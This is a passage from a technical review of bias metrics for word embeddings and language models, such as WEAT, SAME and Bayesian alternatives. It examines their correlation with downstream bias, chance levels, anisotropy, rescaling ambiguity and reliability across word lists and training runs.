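WEAT may have done badly because it measured a different bias from the task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used WEAT's standard lists, which contrast careers with family, and mathematics or science with the arts. Their coreference test, WinoBias, checks whether a system links "he" to the physician and "she" to the secretary. They considered this as close a match as possible, since both use common career words. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, disagreed and repeated the English experiments with words taken from the downstream tests. For WinoBias, they used its male and female jobs as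 targets and "he, him" and "she, her" as attributes.

They created 45 embeddings with different levels of bias. This table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT's effect size and downstream bias, for word2vec and fastText together.

| Downstream test | Words taken from the test | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference (WinoBias), gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech detection, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
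| Hate speech detection, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, the correlation rose from about zero to about 0.9 with the same formula. An untrustworthy score can evidently rank embeddings well if its two target groups match the relevant stereotype. WEAT's mathematical flaws were therefore not the main cause of the earlier result, and a score that meets both requirements would probably have done no better with target words that didn't match the stereotype.

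The correlation of 0.9 is not quite as impressive as it looks, though, because Katô and Miyao also used expanded versions of the matching lists to make the embeddings more or less biased. They moved the vectors for these jobs towards or away from the gendered words, then measured the effect on the same jobs. This is good evidence that moving the vectors changes how the coreference system behaves, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank embeddings that differ for other reasons, such as training text or method.

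For hate speech detection, the correlations stayed small even with matching words. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful, so the system's decisions depend on more than the associations of single words. Still, with matching words, all eight of WEAT's correlations with precision and recall had the signs they had predicted. There may be a weak relationship, although the eight results are not independent, because precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions.

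A WEAT effect size of 0 did not correspond to a downstream gap of 0 either. An embedding with that effect size could still produce a coreference system with a gap of about 0.1 in its F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall. Katô and Miyao therefore advise against replacing the downstream test with WEAT, even though the two correlate strongly.

SAME ignores signs, which would be a problem in this experiment because debiasing can go too far and tie physicians to women and secretaries to men. WEAT's effect size and the WinoBias gap are then negative, but SAME would give such an embedding a high score. Katô and Miyao changed another score, which measures negative sentiment, because it had the same problem. SAME could still predict the size of the gap, but not its direction.

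Matching words also mattered for a score that does not rely on cosines. Earlier work had found that compression, a score of how easily a classifier can extract gender from a model's vectors, correlated strongly with several measures of downstream bias. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the analysis but calculated compression on WinoBias instead of the downstream task's dataset, the correlation disappeared (R² = 0.025).

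### The choice of vectors matters too

Models such as BERT produce many vectors for the same word, so researchers must also choose which vectors to use. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) surveyed bias scores for these models. Some researchers use the vector of a marker at the start of the sentence, some use the vector of the target word itself, and others take vectors from the first four layers instead of the last. The results can differ greatly, so two published WEAT scores for BERT and RoBERTa may differ because of the choice of vectors. A score with a fixed range would not solve this.

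Delobelle and colleagues found that many scores were incompatible with one another, and recommended avoiding embedding-based scores and using downstream tests instead. Yet some variants of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in BiasInBios, a test in which a system predicts people's occupations from their biographies. That analysis covered only five models, too few for even a correlation of 0.85 to be statistically significant, so it is weak evidence for or against using embedding-based scores.

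### What fine-tuning does to the bias

Most downstream systems start from a general language model and fine-tune it for a task. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested whether bias in the general model carries over. It found that reducing bias in the general model may not help after fine-tuning, and that improving the fine-tuning data is more promising. If so, even a perfect measurement of bias in a model's embeddings could be a poor guide to bias in the finished system.

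But the general model still matters, because Steed and colleagues also found that simply changing how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data was ineffective when the model had already been pre-trained. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more promising results for early intervention. Its method fine-tunes a model on one task with a bias-reducing objective, then fine-tunes it again on another task without one. In tests on hate speech detection, toxicity detection, occupation prediction and coreference, the method could reduce bias in the second task.

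The two results are compatible, because some ways of reducing bias may survive fine-tuning while others do not. Neither result shows that a change in WEAT or SAME would reveal which ones survive.

### Schröder and colleagues' reply

Schröder and colleagues argue that downstream tests cannot replace embedding scores. A downstream result mixes the bias of the embeddings with bias from the task and its training data, so it may be unreliable for comparing embeddings that have no specific use yet. The findings on fine-tuning support this point, but they also support relying on downstream tests instead when there is a specific use, because users then need to know the combined bias.

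The best argument for cosine scores is that applications such as document clustering use cosine similarity directly, with no further training between the embeddings and the result. Coreference and hate speech systems are trained further on top of the embeddings, so results from them may not apply to applications like clustering.

In their 2024 revision of *The SAME Score*, Schröder and colleagues also challenged the claim that the link with downstream bias is negligible. Instead of artificial ratios, they used existing data: biographies labelled by occupation (BIOS), online comments labelled for toxicity (Jigsaw), and pairs of more and less stereotyped sentences (CrowS-Pairs). They report a substantial relationship between SAME and downstream bias. This fits Katô and Miyao's finding that embedding scores predict downstream bias in some settings. It does not contradict Goldfarb-Tarrant and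 colleagues, who found no relationship that holds in all settings and did not test SAME.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In earlier drafts, Schröder and colleagues conceded that no cosine score fully captures a model's bias, and recommended a downstream test for any model intended for deployment.

### Current language models

Recent studies of large language models mostly measure associations in the text the models produce. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the upper class. To measure association, he had each model divide 100 points among possible backgrounds for a surname, such as more and less prestigious universities. To measure bias in decisions, he had each model score applicants whose profiles differed only in the name, for jobs, university places,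 research fellowships and legal aid.

Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames 62 more points for high status than it gave common surnames, and GPT-5.4 Nano gave them 6 more. But in five of the eight models, including Gemini, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation between association and decision bias across the models was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

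The study shows that a model can have a strong association and show little bias in its decisions. It provides much weaker evidence on whether association predicts bias where decisions are biased, because the decisions it measured showed so little bias. With eight models, a correlation of 0.20 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that even the bias in a model's written reasoning correlates less with the bias in its answers than one might expect. They gave five language models questions that invite stereotyped answers, such as who committed a crime when the text does not say. The correlation was mostly below 0.6. But when they inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers. A moderate correlation therefore doesn't rule out a causal effect,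 and this may also be true of embeddings.

Neither study calculated WEAT, SAME or any other cosine score, so neither can show whether meeting the two requirements helps with current models. No independent group appears to have tested SAME on older models either, so the only evidence that it tracks bias better than WEAT comes from the researchers who designed it.

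## Are equal minimum and maximum values enough for a fair comparison?

Equal limits are not enough, because magnitude comparability fixes only the minimum and maximum scores. Two models can have the same limits and still get different scores for equal biases. Schröder and colleagues called equal limits "a necessary condition" when they defined the requirement. In *The SAME Score*, however, they concluded from their two requirements that SAME "can be compared between different embedding models". That conclusion doesn't follow. For some uses, equal limits are not necessary either.

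### Scores that meet the requirements and still mislead

A score that gives every model the same number is magnitude-comparable, because its minimum and maximum are the same for every model. Schröder and colleagues' theorem on the Direct Bias includes such a score, since it covers every c ≥ 0. With c = 0, the Direct Bias is 1 for any targets in any model, under the usual convention that 0⁰ = 1.

Trustworthiness rules out a constant score, but a score that is 0 if every target is neutral and 1 otherwise still meets both requirements, even though it gives every real model a 1.

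Squaring the cosines can reverse a ranking, as it did with the Direct Bias. This can happen even when the squared and unsquared versions of a score both meet the two requirements. In this invented example, each model has two job titles, and SAME scores each title by its cosine with the bias direction.

| Model | Word scores | Average | Average of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
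| 2 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The targets' mean absolute bias and mean squared bias both range from 0 to 1 in every model, and both are 0 only when every target is neutral. Yet model 1 has the higher mean absolute bias, while model 2 has the higher mean squared bias. Squaring suits someone who considers one severe bias worse than two moderate ones. The formal requirements can't settle which average to use, because the choice depends on a judgement about harm.

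The definition even allows the formula to change from model to model. Suppose a score averages the word scores in models with a mean attribute difference above 0.5, and averages their squares in all others. Its minimum is always 0 and its maximum is always 1, but a job title with a word score of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in some models and 0.25 in others.

A stricter requirement would solve this. The score would have to be the same function of the targets' cosines with the bias direction in every model, as it is for SAME. Even then, the comparison is fair only if equal cosines mean equal bias in different models.

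### The same cosine can mean different things

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 in every model, but the same cosine can correspond to very different human ratings of similarity in different models. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared cosines from six sentence encoders with human ratings of sentence similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. Across the encoders, the share of test pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5%, while people rated 24.5% of the pairs that high.

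The encoders largely agreed on which pairs were more similar, and their rank correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.813 to 0.864. Tacheny therefore kept the embeddings unchanged and fitted an increasing function for each encoder to convert its cosines into human ratings. This lowered the average difference between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to less than 0.08. On two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, the converted scores no longer matched the ratings, but the encoders still agreed with one another about as well.

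Calibrating a bias score this way would be harder. A pair of sentences has one human rating, which can serve as the reference for every encoder. But the bias of "nurse" differs from model to model, so researchers would need versions of each model with known biases, like the copies of BERT that Schröder and colleagues trained.

### Chance levels depend on the number of dimensions

A word with no relation to gender will hardly ever be at exactly 90 degrees to the bias direction. *The SAME Score* does not correct for this, but the size of the effect is easy to calculate. *ABID* (2020) gives the exact distribution of the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions. Its mean is 0 and its variance works out at 1/d. With many dimensions it is close to a bell curve, so the average absolute cosine is about

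√(2 / (πd))

This is the SAME score expected by chance with two groups. With more groups, SAME measures how much of a target's vector lies in the space spanned by the differences between the groups. Each additional group normally adds a dimension to that space, which raises the score expected by chance.

| Dimensions | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.109 |
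| 768 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.029 |

If job titles had nothing to do with gender in either of two models, a model with 300 dimensions would still have a SAME score almost four times as high as one with 4,096. A score of 0.04 is below chance in the smaller model and about three times the chance level in the larger one. The same problem affects comparisons between types of bias within one model. Schröder and colleagues used two groups for gender and five for religion, so in a model with 768 dimensions, religion would score more than twice as high as gender by chance.

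Multiplying SAME by √d would give every model a chance level of about 0.80 for two groups. But the maximum would then be 17 with 300 dimensions and 64 with 4,096, so the score would no longer be magnitude-comparable.

A percentile would avoid this conflict. Each target's score would be the share of random directions that have a smaller absolute cosine with the bias direction than the target does. This score runs from 0 to 1, is 0 only for neutral targets, and averages 0.5 by chance in any number of dimensions. However, with 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 already scores above 0.99, so a slight bias and a severe one get almost the same score.

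Whether a chance association should count as bias depends on what the score is used for. If a job title is closer to "he" by accident, a search tool that relies on the embedding will still treat it as closer. But to tell whether a model has learned a stereotype, we need to know what score to expect from a model that hasn't.

### Real embeddings crowd into a narrow cone

The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) similarly derives that random cosines stay within about 1/√d of zero, but only for vectors with no common average direction. In many language models, the vectors share a strong common direction, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. Parupudi (2026) measured this in 19 encoders in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. The four in this table all have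 768 dimensions. The last column gives the number of dimensions each encoder really uses, calculated from Parupudi's estimate of the share.

| Encoder | Average cosine between random texts | Dimensions really used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | about 2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | about 23 |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | about 50 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | about 170 |

This crowding can lower or raise the chance level of SAME. If the bias direction is at right angles to the common direction, only the part of each vector outside the common direction can point towards a group. When random texts have an average cosine of ρ, that part makes up about 1 − ρ of the squared length. If it is spread evenly over the dimensions, the chance level is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which lowers it to about 0.019 in BERT and 0.002 in GPT-2.

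But the variance is spread unevenly. In GPT-2, a single coordinate accounts for 41% of it, and a bias direction that partly follows this coordinate will have a higher chance level. The bias direction may also lean towards the common direction. If their cosine is 0.1 in GPT-2, nearly every text will have a SAME score of about 0.1, whether or not it has anything to do with gender. Job titles and the names of fruits would then both appear skewed towards the same gender.

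The formula is therefore only a rough guide for real models. Researchers can measure the chance level by calculating SAME for several thousand words unrelated to gender, and report that level next to the score for job titles.

Cosines also carry less information about meaning in crowded models. Parupudi found an average rank correlation of 0.324 between cosines and human labels in the nine most crowded encoders, compared with 0.602 in the other ten. Removing the ten strongest directions raised the crowded encoders' average to 0.417. The crowded group includes GPT-2, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and BERT, and Schröder and colleagues published mean attribute differences for all four.

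Word frequency and text length also affect cosines, and giving scores the same minimum and maximum values doesn't correct for either effect. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression in which each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the cosine between two uses with the same meaning by about 0.01. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites two studies in which longer texts had vectors that were closer together.

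### How well SAME ranks different models

Schröder and colleagues' 2024 revision of *The SAME Score* directly tests whether SAME can rank models. They selected models whose downstream bias was more than one standard deviation from the average, then checked how often each score identified the more biased model in a pair. Guessing would be right half the time. The WEAT column uses generalised WEAT for race and religion, which have more than two groups.

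| Test | SAME | WEAT | Direct Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Toxic comments, race | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Toxic comments, religion | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Toxic comments, gender | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Stereotyped sentences, race | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Stereotyped sentences, religion | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Stereotyped sentences, gender | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
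| Stereotyped sentences, age | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

SAME did best or tied for best in six of the eight tests, but its average accuracy was only 0.59, compared with 0.55 for WEAT, and it usually picked the wrong model in two tests. Schröder and colleagues point out that the stereotyped sentences measure bias in one particular direction, while SAME ignores direction. That could explain the result for gender, where WEAT was always right. But WEAT was always wrong on age, so its success on gender may be luck.

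These comparisons should have been easy, since they left out models with average bias. When the researchers included all models, the set scores rarely had a significant correlation with downstream bias. Most of the clearer relationships they report are at other levels, such as between occupations within one model. The test shows that a score can meet both requirements and still be a poor guide to which model will behave worse. SAME may still measure the embeddings correctly, because downstream bias also has other causes.

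### Does a fair comparison need equal limits?

A fair comparison needs a common unit, and a common maximum is only one way to get one. We can compare two people's heights without knowing the greatest possible height, because a centimetre is the same for both. Using a common maximum is the right way if the question is how biased a model is relative to the most biased arrangement its attribute vectors allow.

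Suppose the cosine between "engineer" and the bias direction is 0.3 and the mean attribute difference is 1, so the word score is 0.30. Suppose "he" and "she" then move towards each other along the line between them until the mean attribute difference is 0.01, while "engineer" stays where it is. The word score falls by 99% to 0.003, but SAME remains 0.30.

The raw gap is the better measure for a search tool that ranks candidates by their cosine with "engineer". For example, two profiles might differ only in gender and have the vectors of "he" and "she". If a relevant skill changes the cosine by 0.05, a gap of 0.30 outweighs several skills, while a gap of 0.003 affects the ranking only when two candidates are almost tied.

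Raw gaps can't be safely compared between models either. In GPT-2, random texts have an average cosine of 0.996, so a relevant skill may also change the cosine by only a few thousandths, in which case a gap of 0.003 would matter a great deal. The best measure for this tool is probably the gender gap divided by the typical effect of a relevant skill. This ratio has no fixed maximum, so it is not magnitude-comparable, but it suits this tool better than SAME does.

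SAME is more suitable for a classifier that reads biographies without names or pronouns. The classifier never uses the vectors for "he" and "she", so moving them cannot make it fairer. Its fairness depends on where the vectors for the biographies lie, and further training can amplify even small differences between them. SAME is also more robust to superficial debiasing. A method that only pulled the pronouns together would leave "engineer" and "nurse" as far apart as before, so it would not improve the SAME score.

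However, SAME gives a tiny difference between groups the same weight as a large one. With a mean attribute difference of 0.01, a small change to the word lists can completely change the bias direction. With three or more groups, the problem can arise within a single model. Suppose the groups' average vectors are (0, 0, 0.6), (0.5, 0, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.01, 0.6). The target (0, 1, 0) has associations of 0, 0 and 0.01, which are almost equal, yet its SAME score is 1, the maximum. The target (1, 0, 0) has associations of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and also scores 1.

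### Can training make cosines arbitrary?

A more basic objection is that the cosines themselves may depend on arbitrary details of training. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) makes this argument about recommender systems. These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. If we triple the first coordinate of every item and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, all the predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items change.

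To calculate the consequence for bias scores, let "he" be (1, 1), "she" (−1, 1) and "engineer" (1, 2), and suppose training allows the same kind of rescaling.

| First coordinate | Mean attribute difference | WEAT word score | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| divided by 3 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| unchanged | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| multiplied by 3 | 1.90 | 1.58 | 0.83 |

All three versions make the same predictions, and SAME has the same minimum and maximum in each, but its value varies from 0.16 to 0.83. Rescaling a coordinate can even make a neutral target non-neutral. If "he" is (2, 1) and "she" is (1, 2), the target (1, 1) has a SAME score of 0. Tripling the first coordinate of all three vectors raises that score to 0.05.

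Whether this freedom to rescale exists depends on how training penalizes large numbers. Steck and colleagues showed that it exists if the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices. In one extreme case, a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the cosines are unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. They proved these results only for linear models, but expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

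Word embeddings have the same ambiguity. Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model with Rectification*, had already shown that word2vec's skip-gram objective stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the word vectors, as long as the context vectors undergo the matching inverse transformation. They note that this also applies to GloVe. In their toy example, such a transformation changes the cosine between two words from 0 to 0.99. They prove that a separate penalty on the word and context vectors fixes the angles.

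Training favors some of these solutions over others. Word2vec starts from tiny vectors and changes them in small steps. In the limit of very small steps, this keeps each coordinate's total size balanced between word and context vectors, which rules out the stretching shown in the table. This argument does not carry over to GloVe, which adapts its step size separately for each parameter. GloVe's cosines do carry information, since Caliskan and colleagues' scores for occupations closely tracked the share of women in them. But a high correlation within one embedding does not show that another embedding has the same scaling.

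Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If training keeps every vector at length 1, rescaling a coordinate would change some of the lengths, so the ambiguity disappears. The proof fails in some special cases. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can both keep length 1 while one coordinate grows and the other shrinks, which can change their cosine from 0 to 0.5. But no such rescaling is possible with thousands of words in varied positions, so the conclusion holds in practice.

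The reply does little to help users of WEAT or SAME, however. Bouhsine concedes that scaling vectors to length 1 after training does not remove the ambiguity, and cosine scores scale word2vec, GloVe and BERT vectors in this way. Even when a model's cosines are unique, they do not have the same meaning in every model. E5, one of the encoders in Tacheny's study, was trained with a cosine objective, yet 82.6% of its test pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8.

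Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the argument to the hidden layers of neural networks, where the next layer can undo a linear transformation. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, such a transformation changed the cosines between hidden vectors by 0.13 on average without changing any prediction. A simple version is possible in BERT, whose last layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. The part that predicts words begins with a linear step, so one can triple a coordinate in the last layer and undo the change in that step.

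Cain discusses whitening as one way to fix the scale. Whitening transforms the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which removes the effect of any earlier linear transformation on the cosines. It would also bring the chance level of SAME closer to the formula. But it removes real differences between models in how much of their variation is related to gender. After whitening, SAME could still show whether job titles are more gendered than other words in the same model, but not whether gender plays a larger part in one model than in another.

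### Does trustworthiness demand too much?

A trustworthy score gives its "no bias" value only when the measured associations are exactly equal, which practically never happens in a real model. Taken literally, this requirement is too strict to identify an acceptable model. It is also too weak to rank biased models, because it does not restrict how the score behaves once there is any bias.

Exact cancellation is still a useful test of formulas. If opposite biases can cancel exactly in a formula, they will usually come close to cancelling in real data. For example, word scores of 0.30, 0.01 and −0.29 have a plain average of only 0.007.

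But a formula can meet both requirements and still give a score near 0 when opposite biases cancel out. One example is the absolute value of the plain average plus one thousandth of the average absolute word score, all divided by 1.001. The result ranges from 0 to 1 in every model and is 0 only if every target is neutral. For word scores of 0.30, 0 and −0.30, it is 0.0002.

It would be better to require the score to be at least a fixed share, such as half, of the average absolute word score. SAME meets this requirement because it equals that average, but the doctored formula fails it.

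One could also relax the definition of bias and treat a target as neutral if its word score is below some tolerance, but the same tolerance can mean different things in different models. A SAME word score of 0.03 is below the chance level with 300 dimensions but more than twice the chance level with 4,096, and the chance level may be different in a crowded model. Any tolerance therefore has to come from measurements in each model, such as the scores of words unrelated to the groups.

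## What do statistical alternatives to a single score offer?

Statistical alternatives show how much a bias score depends on the chosen words, the training run and chance, which a fixed range does not show. Most do not solve the problem of scale, because a cosine gap of 0.05 can mean different things in two models even when it is estimated precisely. The exception is a score based on word counts in the training text instead of vector comparisons, but it measures the text rather than the model.

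### Averages taken before the test

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, argue that the main fault of WEAT and MAC is averaging the data too early. Both scores average the cosines for each word and then average those averages. An average of four cosines looks the same as an average of forty, although the second rests on more evidence. Averages also vary less than the cosines behind them, so a small difference between two groups can look large next to the spread of the averages.

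To show the danger, they simulated an embedding without bias, with eight targets in each group and eight words in each attribute set. They drew all 256 cosines from one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, about the spread they had seen among neutral words. They picked one unusual sample, with an effect size of 1.27 and a p-value of about 0.01 in WEAT's permutation test. A plot of its cosines showed no pattern beyond a few outliers. When they compared the two target groups on the individual cosines, the difference was significant for one attribute set (p = 0.02) but not for the other (p = 0.22).

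They then drew 10,000 more samples and reported that about 38% had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. That figure, which would make a high effect size nearly worthless as evidence, cannot be right. With eight targets in each group, an effect size of 1.27 corresponds to a t-statistic of 3.08, and chance produces one that extreme in less than 1% of samples. The axis of their plot also runs to 5, although an effect size cannot exceed 2, so the code probably calculated something else.

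The rest of the simulation supports the permutation test. For WEAT's test statistic, the 10,000 samples give a p-value of 0.01, close to the permutation test's 0.011. The two comparisons of individual cosines also don't show that averaging exaggerates, because each uses only half the data. WEAT tests whether the groups differ in their *relative* closeness to the two attribute sets. Testing for this difference with all 256 cosines gives a p-value of about 0.015.

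The objection applies more strongly to the effect size. Suppose the true mean word scores of two target groups differ by 0.04, and individual cosines vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.08. Longer attribute lists average out more of this variation, which shrinks the effect size's denominator.

| Words in each attribute set | Gap between the groups | Standard deviation within the groups | Effect size |
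|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The effect size nearly triples while the gap stays the same. Two papers that test the same model, one with short lists and the other with long lists, can therefore report very different effect sizes, even though the limits are −2 and 2 in both.

### A model of every pair of words

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose to keep every cosine and fit a statistical model to all of them. Each data point is the cosine distance between a group word, such as "muslim", and one other word. The other word belongs to one of four categories:

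- a stereotype of the same group
- a stereotype of a different group
- a word about people in general, such as "breakfast"
- a neutral word, such as "tomato"

The last two categories are control groups, which WEAT and MAC lack. The religion lists contain 15 group words and 11 stereotype words, or 165 pairs, not counting the controls.

The model assumes that the distances for a group word w and one category follow a bell curve around an average. Each group word has four such averages. For stereotypes of its own group, the average is a_w, and the model assumes

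a_w ~ Normal(ā, σ_a)

where ā is the overall average across group words and σ_a measures how much they differ. The other three categories work the same way. "Muslim" has only four stereotype words, so the model pulls its average towards the overall one, which makes it less sensitive to a single odd word.

Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a distribution of what the researchers expect before they see the data. Here the prior for each overall average is a bell curve centered on 1, the distance between unrelated words, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value is. Instead of one number, the researchers report an interval that contains 89% of the posterior for each average. For religion, they report 4 overall intervals and 60 for individual group words.

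They applied the model to embeddings trained on Google News, web text (GloVe) and Reddit. In all three, words for a religion were not systematically closer to that religion's stereotypes than to those of other religions. In the Reddit embeddings, gendered words were on average about 0.6 from the stereotypes of both their own and the opposite gender, compared with about 0.9 from the control words. Even in WEAT's test of flowers and insects, the associated words were only slightly closer than neutral ones.

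The control words also help interpret MAC. Manzini and colleagues treated a religion score of 0.859, an average cosine of about 0.14, as a sign of bias. This table gives the share of individual cosines on Reddit that were within 0.14 of zero.

| Words paired with the religious words | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes of the same religion | 36% | 63% |
| Stereotypes of other religions | 43% | 63% |
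| Words about people | 55% | 59% |
| Neutral words | 56% | 59% |

Before debiasing, 44% of the cosines with neutral words were already outside the band. The stereotypes did lie outside it more often, so the controls do not show that there was no bias, only that a distance of 1 is the wrong reference point. (The neutral list could be cleaner, since it includes "despicable" and "militias".)

After debiasing, the intervals for single words showed problems that did not appear in the overall averages. In the religion test, the averages moved together, which would suggest success, but the relative distances for "muslim" did not change, while "christian" and "jew" switched from being closer to one kind of stereotype to being closer to the other. In the race test, the averages aligned mainly because "asian" and "asia" had moved much closer to stereotypes of other groups. MAC rose in both tests and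 could not have revealed these problems.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that the usual word lists are too short to support claims of systematic bias, and that researchers should not aim for a single number. If one is still needed, they suggest reporting the difference between a group's average distance to words for its stereotypes and its average distance to words about people, along with the uncertainty in that difference.

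### Wide intervals can hide a consistent difference

The Bayesian results are weaker evidence against bias than they seem. The researchers judge differences by whether two intervals overlap, which they call a crude approximation. Suppose each of 14 gendered words is exactly 0.03 closer to its own stereotypes than to the opposite ones, but the words vary in how close they are to both sets, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average closeness to each set then has an interval of roughly ±0.04, so the two intervals overlap widely even though all 14 words show the same difference. WEAT's word score avoids this problem because it subtracts one association from the other for each word.

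Individual cosines are not independent observations either. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for recruitment, makes this point about tests that compare pairs of biographies. Each biography appears in thousands of pairs, so counting every pair as a separate observation greatly overstates the sample size. The audit instead treats each profession as one observation and resamples the professions 2,000 times to get a confidence interval.

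The same applies to word lists. If "secretary" happens to be close to all gendered words, it affects 14 pairs at once, and the Bayesian model has no term for this shared effect. Averaging each word's cosines before testing, which Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak criticise, is a standard remedy for this dependence. A model with a separate term for each word in a pair would be better than either approach.

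### Other words and other training runs

A score is reliable if it gives consistent results when something irrelevant changes. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) varied the pair of words that stands for gender, scoring 320 professions in word2vec with ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". Kappa in this table measures how well the ten pairs agree on which gender a profession leans towards, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A large change is at least one standard deviation, calculated over about 48,000 common words.

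| Score | Kappa | Share of pair changes that caused a large change in score |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT's word score | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood score | 0.29 | 71% |

The neighbourhood score compares how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean towards each gender. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way on WEAT's word score with all ten word pairs. The directions from "gal" and "guy" hardly agreed with those from "Gal" and "Guy" (kappa 0.03). With "she" and "he", "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female.

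Differences in range explain little of this instability. With one pair of words, RIPA divides by the distance between them, so a pair that lies further apart does not automatically give larger scores. Yet large changes were only three percentage points less common for RIPA than for WEAT's word score. RIPA also keeps the length of the target's vector, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by distance. But a change of scale cannot turn a male-leaning word into a female-leaning one.

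Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested more sources of variation. They trained word2vec and GloVe each 32 times on each of three corpora (two Reddit forums and a set of Wikipedia articles), changing only the random seed. They scored the embeddings with 23 gender pairs and the same three formulas as Zhang and colleagues.

The random seed affected the scores least. For most words, agreement between training runs was above 0.6, where 1 is perfect, though it was lower for rare words than for common ones. Agreement between the three formulas was mostly low, and the choice between word2vec and GloVe explained 43% of the variation in it.

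That low agreement may partly result from the scores being in different units. Scores from WEAT's formula and RIPA were strongly correlated across words, at 0.92. Du and colleagues mention normalised magnitudes, but their agreement formula contains no normalisation, and it gives a lower result when the scores have different spreads. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.053 for WEAT's word score and 0.239 for RIPA. Two perfectly correlated scores with those spreads would have an agreement of only 0.42.

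Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Du and colleagues found that gender pairs were mostly consistent with one another. The two results are compatible because Du's group used Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items. With 23 pairs, an alpha of 0.7, the usual threshold for "acceptable", requires an average correlation between pairs of only about 0.09. A long list can therefore give a stable average even if its individual pairs disagree, which is a good reason to use many pairs rather than "she" and "he" alone.

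Resampling the word lists shows how much a result depends on them. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) did this for a WEAT-style score in embeddings from different years. For each year, it drew new lists from the original gender and topic words 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and reported the range that contained 95% of the scores. In models that give a word a different vector in each sentence, scores also vary with the sentences used. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) notes that CEAT, an extension of WEAT, treats the sentence as a source of variation.

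### Common words lean male

Some errors remain even with long lists and many training runs. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) calculated WEAT's word score for the whole vocabulary of word2vec and GloVe embeddings. Very common words leaned male on average in both, and rarer words leaned female in GloVe.

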